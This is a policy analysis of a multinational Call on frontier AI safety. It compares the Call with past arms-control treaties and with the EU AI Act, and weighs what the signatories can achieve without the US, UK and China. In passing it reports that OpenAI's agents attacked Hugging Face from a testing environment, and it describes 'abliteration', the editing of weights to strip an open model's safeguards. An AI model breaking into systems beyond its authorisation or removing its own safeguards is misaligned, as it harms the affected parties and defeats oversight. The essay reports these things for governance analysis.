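Which arrangement would work better depends on the countries involved. If a Canadian company's AI agent broke into a Kenyan bank, the US-China channel would not apply, but the leaders of Canada and Kenya have both signed the Call. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese bank, the US-China channel would work better, because the officials who could stop the agent could directly contact those who might otherwise retaliate, without waiting for a common body to be created.

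### Limited cooperation or a way round everyone else?

Trump's conduct is the best evidence that the United States and China will cooperate on AI safety when the arrangement is bilateral and nobody outside supervises it. Twice in two months, he rejected global rules in front of other leaders and then reached an agreement with Xi within days. In both cases he gave up very little. No UN official would see the alerts, and no inspector would visit an American company.

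People who study such talks have reasons to expect this pattern. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that Washington and Beijing can keep dialogues going when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part, and they do not list trust as a condition. Edelman, an American expert on the subject, similarly told Brookings (2026) in July that talks with China on AI rested on mutual interest, not mutual trust.

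This explanation fits the United States better than China, because Trump accepts a bilateral channel in place of wider rules, while Xi has asked for both. The deal includes no supervision, not even a way for the two governments to check on each other. If China's leaders hid an incident, the Americans would have to discover it by other means. Agreeing to such a channel is easy, so the deal is weak evidence that either government would accept harder terms, such as supervision.

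The less favorable interpretation is that the deal lets the United States and China bypass other countries. The two would decide between themselves which incidents were serious, and the countries where the damage occurred might never learn of the alert. Each government could also cite the channel as proof that it was acting responsibly, and feel less pressure to join a wider system.

The Cold War gives this worry some support. By April 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union had had a hotline for more than 20 years, but Sweden learned of the Chernobyl nuclear accident from radiation alarms at one of its own power stations. The hotline did not prevent a wider agreement, however. Within five months of the accident, governments had agreed a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents to other countries that may be affected, and both superpowers signed it. Similarly, nothing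 in the American or Chinese announcement stops either government from sharing reports more widely, and the Center on International Cooperation suggests that the bilateral deal and the coalitions of like-minded states might eventually come together through UN processes.

The charge of bypassing is accurate about who is left out, but there is little sign that the two governments intended it. They began planning their talks four months before the Call, and the channel has no known staff or rules, so it does not yet bypass anybody. That could change if the dialogue develops. Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, a subject close to the Call's first request. If American and Chinese officials agreed on such methods, most of the world's leading developers would have a reason to adopt them, and the signatories would have had no part in writing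 them. So far this is an American expectation, and China's published summary of the dialogue mentions only risks and benefits.

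## How earlier agreements fared when major powers stayed out

Governments have made agreements without the major powers before, and how well these worked depended largely on what the major powers were expected to give up. The landmine ban of 1997 seems to have influenced several countries that never joined it. No nuclear-armed state has disarmed because of the nuclear weapons ban of 2017. The AI declarations since 2023 required so little that it is hard to tell what difference a missing signature made. The United States, the United Kingdom and China have all changed position from one declaration to the next.

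### Four AI declarations

| Declaration | Signatories | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | Declined | Declined | Signed |
| A Coruña, early February 2026 (military AI) | 35 countries at first, later 45 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
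| New Delhi, late February 2026 | 86 countries at first, later 90, and two international organisations | Signed | Signed | Signed |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and said that the companies building them have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. Each government remained free to take its own approach, and the signatories proposed no new institution or way of checking on one another. New Zealand joined in October 2024. Ten of the 20 countries that signed the Call had also attended the summit at Bletchley Park in England. Norway and Finland were among the ten that had not.

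Useful work followed the Bletchley summit. Britain and the United States set up testing institutes, an international group of experts led by Bengio wrote a scientific report on AI safety, and leading companies made safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024. But signing did not bind the next American president. In the week of the summit, Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, without breaking any promise made at Bletchley.

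Three weeks later the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. Its signatories, who included China and India, wanted AI to be open, inclusive and ethical. They linked this to bridging digital divides and to the UN's development goals, according to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada. The US government declined to explain why it had not signed, the Law Gazette reported, but Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry".

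The British government gave reasons and kept to them. A spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the statement. However, it objected to a lack of clarity on global governance and said the signatories had not addressed "harder questions around national security". In March, Clark (2025) added in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that Britain had worked hard on the wording but could not reach agreement on every part. Twycross (2025), another minister, repeated the two main objections in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July.

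Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that the government said the statement did not reflect British policy on opportunity and security. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it would preserve opportunities to work with American partners.

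Britain's concern about security was probably genuine, since the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit. Yet a year later it signed the New Delhi declaration, which was vaguer about governance than the Paris declaration and covered security less. Britain's stated objections therefore cannot explain both decisions. Alignment with the United States fits them better, since the United States also refused to sign in Paris and signed in New Delhi.

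The New Delhi declaration has the most signatures of the four and probably the least content. When it came out, 86 countries and two international organisations supported it, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), with a later list of 90 countries, contains the word "voluntary" ten times and does not contain "risk" or "safety". Governments at Bletchley had called it "especially urgent" to understand the potential risks of advanced AI, whereas in New Delhi they wrote that understanding its "potential security aspects remains important".

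The United States could therefore sign while Kratsios told the same summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. AI companies also promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Nolan that delegates in the corridors had discussed loss of control more urgently than ever, but that this had not made it into the official outcome. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face five months after the summit.

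The American refusal to sign in Paris can explain only part of the weakness of the New Delhi text. India had a reason to write something that Trump's officials would accept. But the Paris signatories had already moved away from the safety concerns of Bletchley, and many of the governments in New Delhi wanted access to AI more than controls on it.

### Fewer signatures on military AI

The United States and China both endorsed the outcome of the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not, and neither endorsed the third, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, gives this sequence and reports that support rose from more than 50 countries to more than 60 and then fell to 40.

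Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration on the day. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 signatories by July.

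Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have given an official reason. Delegates told Reuters that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe had made other countries hesitate. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear being the only ones to keep them.

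The drop in support after the United States left is weak evidence that a great power's absence leads other countries to stay out, because the text became more specific at the same time, and Afina's explanation would apply to some countries whatever Washington did. RSIS does not think the absences have made the summits irrelevant, since two middle powers, the Netherlands and South Korea, started them. But in late February there was no agreement to hold another one. The governments had also left out an expert commission's recommendations for a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS attributes this to caution about the resources that new multilateral platforms need. That caution could also slow work on the kind of institution Støre and Stubb want UN members to explore, even among governments that like the idea.

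Britain signed in A Coruña without the United States, so it does not simply copy American decisions on AI. But signing was politically easy, because the document was one of a series that rarely made the front pages and no British prime minister was about to meet Trump for the first time.

Keeping major powers in a negotiation can also weaken the outcome. The United States and Russia have taken part in UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. In November 2026 the participants agreed to more talks, but opposition from those two and other big arms producers watered down the result and left open whether any future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The governments that wrote the landmine ban faced the same choice in the 1990s and went ahead without the major powers.

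### The landmine ban

In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited other governments to return to Ottawa the following year to sign a complete ban on antipersonnel landmines. UN talks that required consensus had just produced only partial restrictions. Governments that wanted a ban negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997. The United States took part and asked for exceptions, mainly for mines in Korea and for those it packed together with anti-tank mines. The other delegations refused, and President Bill Clinton did not sign.

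The Mine Ban Treaty went ahead without the United States in December 1997, when 122 countries signed it, including Britain and France. China, Russia, India and Pakistan also stayed out. Countries that join must never use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, although many have needed extensions to finish clearing.

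The conduct of the treaty's members is the least disputed part of the record. They have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to *Landmine Monitor*, an annual report by the campaign that promoted the ban. Those mines can no longer hurt anyone, even though the United States and China have not joined the treaty.

Countries outside it changed too, to differing degrees:

- **Production.** More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. *Landmine Monitor* now lists about a dozen as producers, and some of those have not made any for years but will not rule it out.
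- **Trade.** Open trade in the mines had almost stopped by the late 1990s. China stopped exporting them without joining, and since 2005 it has voted for the General Assembly's annual resolution in support of the treaty.
- **Use.** American forces have hardly used antipersonnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War. In most recent years only a handful of governments have laid new ones, with Myanmar and Russia the most persistent.

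The treaty was only partly responsible for the change. The United States had stopped exporting mines in 1992 and had fought its last war using large numbers of them before Axworthy issued his invitation. Public disgust with mines also came before the treaty, which probably helped the change last by giving campaigners a standard to which they could hold countries that had not joined. Every later American president had to adopt and defend a landmine policy.

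Governments have shown the least restraint when they thought they needed mines. Russia has laid them extensively across Ukraine since 2022. In November 2024 Biden approved a transfer of American mines to Ukraine, even though Ukraine belongs to the treaty, which prohibited it from accepting them. *Landmine Monitor* recorded 6,279 people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants of war in 2024, most of them civilians.

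Then members began to leave, starting with Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, then Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus. A member cannot complete a withdrawal while it is at war, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. Other members objected that the treaty does not allow suspension either.

Finland had joined the mine ban treaty only in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines. In 2025 its parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave. Stubb supported the decision, arguing that Finland has a long border with an aggressive neighbour that is outside the treaty and uses mines ruthlessly. Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in and criticised Finland's decision. Stubb and Støre, who launched the Call together in 2026, had therefore disagreed about whether to keep a rule that a dangerous rival rejects.

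This is a fair point, but it does not make Stubb a hypocrite. He accepted restraint until he thought it endangered his country. Trump makes roughly the same argument about AI and China. As Finland's president, Stubb is well placed to understand that argument, and perhaps to see that an appeal to principle will not answer it.

### The nuclear weapons ban

Campaigners took the landmine treaty as a model for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the nuclear treaty, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended the negotiations. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and has more than 70 members, including Ireland, Kazakhstan and South Africa, all three of which signed the Call.

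The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join the ban on nuclear weapons. They argued that its supporters had ignored the security conditions that made nuclear deterrence necessary, and that deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years. In a 2018 joint statement with China and Russia, they added that the ban could undermine the older Non-Proliferation Treaty. Supporters of the ban considered this objection self-serving, because that treaty also obliges the five states to negotiate towards disarmament.

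These statements reflect a fear of disarming first. A country that gave up its nuclear weapons while a rival secretly kept a few would be in great danger, and the ban lacks a complete system for detecting such cheating. It leaves its members to choose later which authority will verify disarmament. The nuclear-armed states could have helped design a better system, but they saw no reason to work on a treaty whose aim they rejected.

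The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has had no visible effect on the arsenals of the nuclear powers that stayed out. In March 2021, two months after it took effect, Britain raised its warhead limit to 260. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 270 warheads in 2017 and at least 600 in 2025. The world total fell over those years, but mainly because the United States and Russia were dismantling warheads they had already retired.

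Supporters of the treaty banning nuclear weapons can point to some banks and pension funds that no longer invest in companies making them. In 2020 the American government also wrote to countries that had joined the treaty and urged them to withdraw. This suggests that it thought the ban had some significance, but not that the ban changed American policy.

Many allies of the nuclear powers also stayed out. Norway hosted the 2013 conference that helped start the campaign for the ban, but like almost all NATO allies, it stayed away from the negotiations. Finland has never joined the ban. Both countries rely on American nuclear protection as NATO members, so they could hardly call the weapons illegitimate. Burnham's position on the Call is similar, because Britain shares the worry but depends on the United States, which causes much of it.

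### Can norms grow without great powers?

Adam Bower, a political scientist at the University of St Andrews, makes the fullest case that a treaty can change what governments regard as acceptable even when the strongest states reject it. His book *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) examines the Mine Ban Treaty and the International Criminal Court. Once most countries treat landmines as illegitimate, a government outside the treaty has to explain why it still wants them, and it may find it easier to change its conduct than to keep explaining.

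On this view, Clinton's refusal in 1997 was not a final defeat for the ban, because American officials could reject its legal force and still follow much of it. The same view implies that the negotiators in Oslo were right to refuse the exceptions, because a treaty that allowed mines wherever an army found them useful would have given campaigners a much weaker basis for their campaign.

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how such a norm spreads. At first, its promoters have to persuade governments one by one. After a tipping point, many others join because they want to belong. Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of the world's states have adopted the norm, and that it also depends on "critical" states, without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. In the landmine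 campaign, Britain and France were critical because they had made mines.

The Call does badly on both the number of its signatories and their importance to AI. Its 20 countries make up about a tenth of the UN's membership, well short of a third, which would be more than 60. None is home to a leading AI developer. Britain probably comes closest to being a critical state within the organisers' reach, since Google DeepMind is based in London, although its parent company is American.

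Sceptics reply that great powers go along with such norms only when they can do without the weapon. A 1996 study of 26 conflicts, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, found that antipersonnel mines had seldom had much effect on the outcome. The study helped the campaign, but it also supports the sceptics, because an army loses little by giving up a weapon of doubtful value. In *House of Cards* (1992), the British-American strategist Colin Gray argued more broadly that rivals could agree on arms control when they hardly needed it, but that it failed when the danger was real.

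Much of the record supports the sceptics. The United States insisted on an exception to the landmine ban for Korea, where its generals most wanted mines, and Finland left the treaty when it began to fear an invasion. The nuclear powers also kept the weapons they valued most.

But usefulness is partly a matter of opinion. In 1990 most armies considered mines ordinary equipment, and opinions changed greatly within a few years. Norms can also limit how states use a weapon they refuse to give up. Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that moral revulsion, as well as fear of retaliation, has helped stop governments from using nuclear weapons since 1945. If she is right, a norm about how states use a weapon may survive where a norm against having it would fail.

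### How far the comparison holds for frontier AI

The signatories want companies to test their models and do not ask anyone to give them up. This makes the nuclear comparison less discouraging than it looks, because a company can submit a model for evaluation and still sell it, and a government can still use it. The first two requests are about conduct, and norms about conduct have the best chance of surviving among powers that value a technology. The third might lead to limits if states ever agreed what to do once a model crossed a threshold. The major powers would probably treat those limits much as they have treated limits on nuclear weapons.

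In other ways frontier AI is a harder case than landmines. Dozens of countries had made or stockpiled mines, so the treaty's members could remove many of them by keeping their own promises. Even if all 20 countries that signed the Call began testing every model built on their territory, the leading laboratories in California and China would not have to change anything. Having the laboratories in so few places could also speed up progress later, since a change of policy in one capital would cover several of them at once, an opportunity the landmine campaigners never had.

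Outsiders can discover a new minefield much more easily than an untested AI model. Mines leave wreckage and wounded people, and *Landmine Monitor* could track their use without any army's permission. A laboratory can skip a test or hide a bad result, and nobody outside may know until something goes wrong. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that states struggle to limit a technology when its military and civilian uses look alike and both sectors depend on it heavily. Inspectors then have to look so closely to catch a cheat that they also learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. Frontier AI fits that description well, since the same model can write software for a bank and plan operations for an army.

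Some parts of the Call would be easier to monitor. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety protocol, and outside evaluators can say whether they had enough access. Journalists and researchers could record this now, without a new institution, and doing so would give companies a reason to worry about their reputation. These records would not show whether a laboratory followed its protocol when it was in a hurry.

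The Mine Ban Treaty's legal force makes it harder to abandon than the Call. The treaty gave its members deadlines and required them to report every year, and Finland had to hold a vote in parliament and give six months' notice before it could leave. A leader who loses interest in the Call can simply stop mentioning it. Much of the treaty's influence on countries outside it also came from the sacrifices its members made, and no signatory of the Call has had to make one yet. But the Call is easy to join, because leaders can add their names without ratification. The United States or the United Kingdom could sign within days of changing its mind.

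Governments change their minds often enough that it is worth planning for. Within 27 months the United States signed at Bletchley, refused in Paris and signed in New Delhi. A new president accounts for the refusal, but not for the later signature, which came when other governments offered a text without any safety demands. The organisers could probably get an American signature by dropping their safety demands too, but the negotiators in Oslo showed that it can be better to keep the demands and wait.

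Companies can also act before their governments do. The United States never joined the ban on landmines, but in April 1997 Human Rights Watch reported in *Exposing the Source* that 17 of the 47 American companies it had identified as suppliers of mine parts had agreed to stop supplying them. Motorola was one of the 17.

A similar case is the November 2026 Paris declaration on AI safety, which is separate from the 2025 statement. Its signatories write in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists the leaders of six countries and the heads of Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, but not Google or any Chinese developer. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s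 Paris Call*, reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration was too weak.

Motorola could stop selling parts for mines with little damage to its business, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except access to their models. Promising tests and shutdown mechanisms does them little harm as long as these rarely delay a release. If a test showed that a valuable new model was unsafe, the company would have to choose between keeping its promise and staying ahead of competitors, and a government that had not signed anything would be less likely to insist that it keep the promise.

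## What the signatories can achieve without the three countries

The signatories can decide what a company must do before it sells a model in their countries, but they cannot order a laboratory in California or Hangzhou to test one. Eight of the signatory countries belong to the European Union, which already has a law on such requirements, so testing is the area where the signatories can achieve most by themselves. They can also share much of what they learn about incidents without anyone else's permission. They could probably get a UN institution created too, but it would have little to verify unless the United States or China let the institution's staff in.

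### Where frontier AI is built

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest public models, are all American, and their closest foreign rivals are Chinese. Britain's main share of the industry is Google DeepMind, which is American-owned. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from the whole of Europe. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so the count probably overstates Europe's share of frontier models.

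Computing power is just as concentrated. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the computing capacity of the large AI clusters they identified in March 2025, and China about 15%. The rest of the world, including Britain and all the signatories, had the other 10% or so. These figures are rough because the researchers could find only a minority of the world's clusters, and companies have built a great deal more since.

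The signatories' developers are small. Canada has Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and Germany has Black Forest Labs, which makes image models. France's Mistral, Europe's leading developer, is a fraction of the size of the largest American companies, according to the NRK article *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026). EU governments hope to catch up by building "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. That plan was stalling when EU leaders held their first AI summit in Dublin on 13 November, according to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

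The signatories matter far more as customers. The EU has about 450 million people, and the leading American developers all want to sell to them.

### Testing a model built in California

A San Francisco company that wants to sell a new model in Germany and Ireland must comply with the EU's AI Act, which applies wherever the company is based. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level that leading models now pass easily. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will.

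It then has to evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must reduce the serious risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply. Companies that follow the code send the Commission a report on the model's risks and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still binds it, so it has to prove compliance another way.

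The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these rules, which is not surprising after four months.

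The Act therefore already gives the signatories much of what they asked of companies, including that the requirements be mandatory. Ursula von der Leyen's signature is also more important than it looks, because her Commission enforces the Act. Signatories outside the EU also benefit, because a company that has tested a model for Europe will usually sell the same model in Kenya and Singapore. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this spillover the Brussels effect.

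The signatories also benefit from a California law that took effect in January 2026, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. The White House wants to override such state laws, so other governments would be unwise to rely on California's.

The biggest gap in the European law concerns models that are not yet on sale. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a testing environment. The Commission regards a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, so a company that later sells the model in Europe may owe some duties from that point. But a company that never offers the model in Europe owes none, even if the model breaks into a computer there.

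A company in San Francisco could also keep its model out of Europe to avoid testing. Meta withheld versions of its Llama models that could interpret images from Europe in 2024, blaming unpredictable European regulation. When this happens, European businesses lose the product and their governments lose influence over it, while criminals elsewhere can still use it against them. The threat to exclude a model works only if the company values European sales more than avoiding the cost and delay of testing. Today's leading developers probably do, since an evaluation costs them little compared with a year of sales in Germany.

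### Testing a Chinese model that anyone can download

The EU would find it much harder to enforce the AI Act against a company in Hangzhou that publishes its model weights. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk. For a model with systemic risk, the Chinese developer therefore has the same legal duties as the Californian one, but the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European office and perhaps no European revenue.

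Withdrawing the model would achieve even less, because no regulator can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek's app from their German stores because the company was sending users' data to China. Even a complete ban on the app would have left the weights online, where any German programmer could download them.

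People who download an open model can remove its safeguards. The companies and governments that signed the November declaration in Paris acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", which means altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests, according to the text on Government.nl. A laboratory's model could therefore pass an honest test, and a week later a stranger could release a version that would have failed. Evaluators of an open model have to try to remove its safeguards, or they will learn little about the model that people end up using.

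The signatories' best option is to test such models as soon as they appear. They need no permission to do this, and they could split the work. Singapore might test for cyberattack risks and Canada for biological weapons risks. If they found a serious problem within days, they could warn hospitals and banks and tell public bodies not to use the model. A company that builds the model into a product for the European market has its own duties, and regulators can visit its office.

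This would be useful, but it is not pre-deployment testing, which the signatories can get only if the Chinese developer cooperates or the Chinese government insists on it. A developer that wants foreign business customers might give evaluators early access to win those customers' trust, though no Chinese company signed in Paris.

### What governments can share about standards and incidents

The request for common standards depends least on the three absent countries. The signatories can quickly agree among themselves to treat any AI agent's entry into a computer system without permission as a serious incident. Signatories outside the EU could also accept the European code of practice as good enough for their own markets, so that companies would not have to meet several sets of rules.

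Besides definitions, the signatories can share the logs of attacks on their own servers, the software flaws that the attackers used and the results of any tests they have run on public models. The governments, researchers and companies in Paris agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format and to create a public repository for them. A Kenyan official with no laboratory could then look up how a model had performed in another laboratory's tests. The participants also recognised the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents.

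The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the Paris declaration names, could help with this. It connects government testing bodies. Its founding members in 2024 included the United States and Britain, as well as Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission, which are all on the Call's launch list. The network works on testing methods and has no power over companies, which is probably why the United States could belong to it.

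The signatories usually lack the company's own record of an incident. The AI Act can get them part of it, because companies with the largest models must report serious incidents to the Commission whether or not the White House approves. Under the code of practice, they have five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

The Act protects business secrets, so the Commission cannot freely forward such a report to Kenya's government. But the Act allows it to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. Signing such arrangements with Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the other non-EU signatories would do more for incident sharing than another declaration. Even then, a company could argue that the Commission has no authority over an accident during internal testing outside Europe.

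Employees are another source. In Paris, governments promised whistleblowers secure channels for reporting serious risks without retaliation. The signatories could open such channels to employees of foreign laboratories, but they could do little to protect an engineer in San Francisco who was fired for using one.

### Creating a UN institution by vote

Article 22 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly create whatever subsidiary bodies it considers necessary. Each of the 193 members has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, while important questions, including the budget, need two thirds. The veto exists only in the Security Council, so the United States, China and Britain could not block an AI institution by voting against it in the General Assembly.

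The Assembly has acted over the objections of great powers before. In 2006 it created the Human Rights Council by 170 votes to 4. The United States voted against it but joined the council three years later. In December 2016, after Russia and China had vetoed several Security Council resolutions on Syria, the Assembly voted 105 to 15, with both countries opposed, to set up a body to collect evidence of crimes committed there.

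The 20 launch countries would need support from many other governments to win such a vote. The 117 votes for the UN's scientific panel in February show that a majority will support a modest AI body, but some of those governments may not want one with verification powers. China would influence many of them and might prefer them to put their effort into WAICO. The permanent members also have some indirect power because any of the five can veto a candidate for secretary-general. António Guterres named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats" in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation, but he leaves office at the end of 2026.

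Money would be a fairly small problem for a body set up without the three countries. The United States is supposed to pay 22% of the UN's regular budget, China about 20% and Britain 4%, nearly half in total, though the United States often pays late or not at all. But a body with a hundred staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, which Norway or the United Arab Emirates could easily pay. The UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Syria relied on voluntary contributions for its first few years.

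Access would be much harder to arrange, because an Assembly resolution cannot make a state admit inspectors. Syria kept the evidence body out for eight years, until Bashar al-Assad's government fell. In the meantime, the body's staff collected documents and testimony elsewhere, and European prosecutors used some of this evidence to put suspects on trial.

An AI institution without access could work in a similar way. It could write standards, test open models, collect incident reports and estimate the size of data centres from satellite images and electricity use, though the images would not show what a company was training inside. It could also call a meeting when a model crossed a capability threshold, but for a closed model it would normally rely on the developer or the developer's government to tell it that this had happened. The signatories can therefore create an office that sets standards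 and convenes states, but verification, the most ambitious of the three jobs they listed, would have to wait.

### Chips, data centres and government contracts

The signatories have some bargaining power that they did not mention in the Call. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The machines contain mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies, so the Dutch and German governments, which both signed, control parts of the supply chain that no one can replace quickly. In theory, they could refuse to license exports until the countries that use the chips agreed to testing rules.

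Withholding ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines would be a poor way to enforce a voluntary statement. ASML's main customers are chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. These companies do not train frontier models, and the machines they already own would keep running. ASML also makes its light sources in California, so Washington could halt production in return. The threat would put less pressure on Beijing because China has never received one of these machines. The Dutch government licensed one for export there in 2018 but let the licence lapse under American pressure before ASML shipped it.

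China can also retaliate. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers began to run short of basic chips, and the Dutch government suspended its takeover order within two months.

The United Arab Emirates can offer AI companies money and electricity. A very large AI campus is under construction in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI among its planned users, and a state-backed Emirati fund has invested in OpenAI. As a landlord and shareholder, the government could ask for safety conditions. But the campus runs on American chips that need American export licences, so the Emiratis depend on the US government at least as much as OpenAI depends on them. They also have little reason to impose conditions that could drive tenants to Saudi Arabia, which would welcome them.

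Buying AI together looks more practical. The signatories' ministries, hospitals and armed forces will spend large sums on it, and their contracts could all require a published safety protocol, access for independent evaluators and prompt notice of incidents. This would need no new treaty or law, and a company that refused would lose those sales but could still sell to other customers. EU governments bought Covid vaccines jointly in 2020 and 2021, so they have experience with joint purchasing and the disputes it can cause.

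The signatories are in a weak position as buyers because they have few alternatives. A ministry whose email, files and AI assistant all come from Microsoft cannot credibly threaten to switch suppliers at short notice. *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026) reports that Nordic and Baltic ministers adopted a joint statement in November about overreliance on a few providers of critical digital services. *Norway and Britain’s AI Pact* (Teige, 2026) reports that the two countries are exploring secure hosting for public-sector computing, apparently for a similar reason.

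American retaliation is the main limit on all of this, including the AI Act. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Carney's government dropped the tax within days. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. After the Commission fined Elon Musk's X €120 million in December 2025 under a different EU law, the State Department barred a former European commissioner from entering the United States. A large fine for OpenAI could well provoke a harsher response.

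The United States also rewards countries that align with it. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported in June that nearly three dozen countries had signed a declaration committing them to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had already joined Pax Silica by early 2026, so they may have signed both the declaration and the Call. If so, they presumably see no contradiction between the two, and they would be unlikely to join a fight against American AI companies.

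### The record to December 2026

About 30 countries had endorsed the Call by 2 November, according to the Slovak news agency story *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (Teraz.sk, 2026). That is about ten more than at the launch, and counting Finland twice would not explain the difference. The signatories are still less than a sixth of the UN's members, and there is no sign that any of the new ones has a leading AI developer.

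In the same story, Norway urged the EU to concentrate on concrete results in AI. That is reasonable to ask of the Commission, which has powers that Støre lacks.

The Paris declaration of 9 November is the most substantial development so far. The French presidency's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists the September Call among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for the participating governments' and companies' cooperation. Nine governments signed the declaration. Five had been on the September Call's launch list (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway), and the other four were Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone.

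In September, Stanciuc listed six important countries missing from the Call, including Britain, France and Japan. Seven weeks later, all three had signed a text on testing, incident reporting and independent evaluation that gives the Call some of the credit. Burnham signed when Macron was the host, the companies attended and the text proposed no UN institution. The signatories in Paris agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

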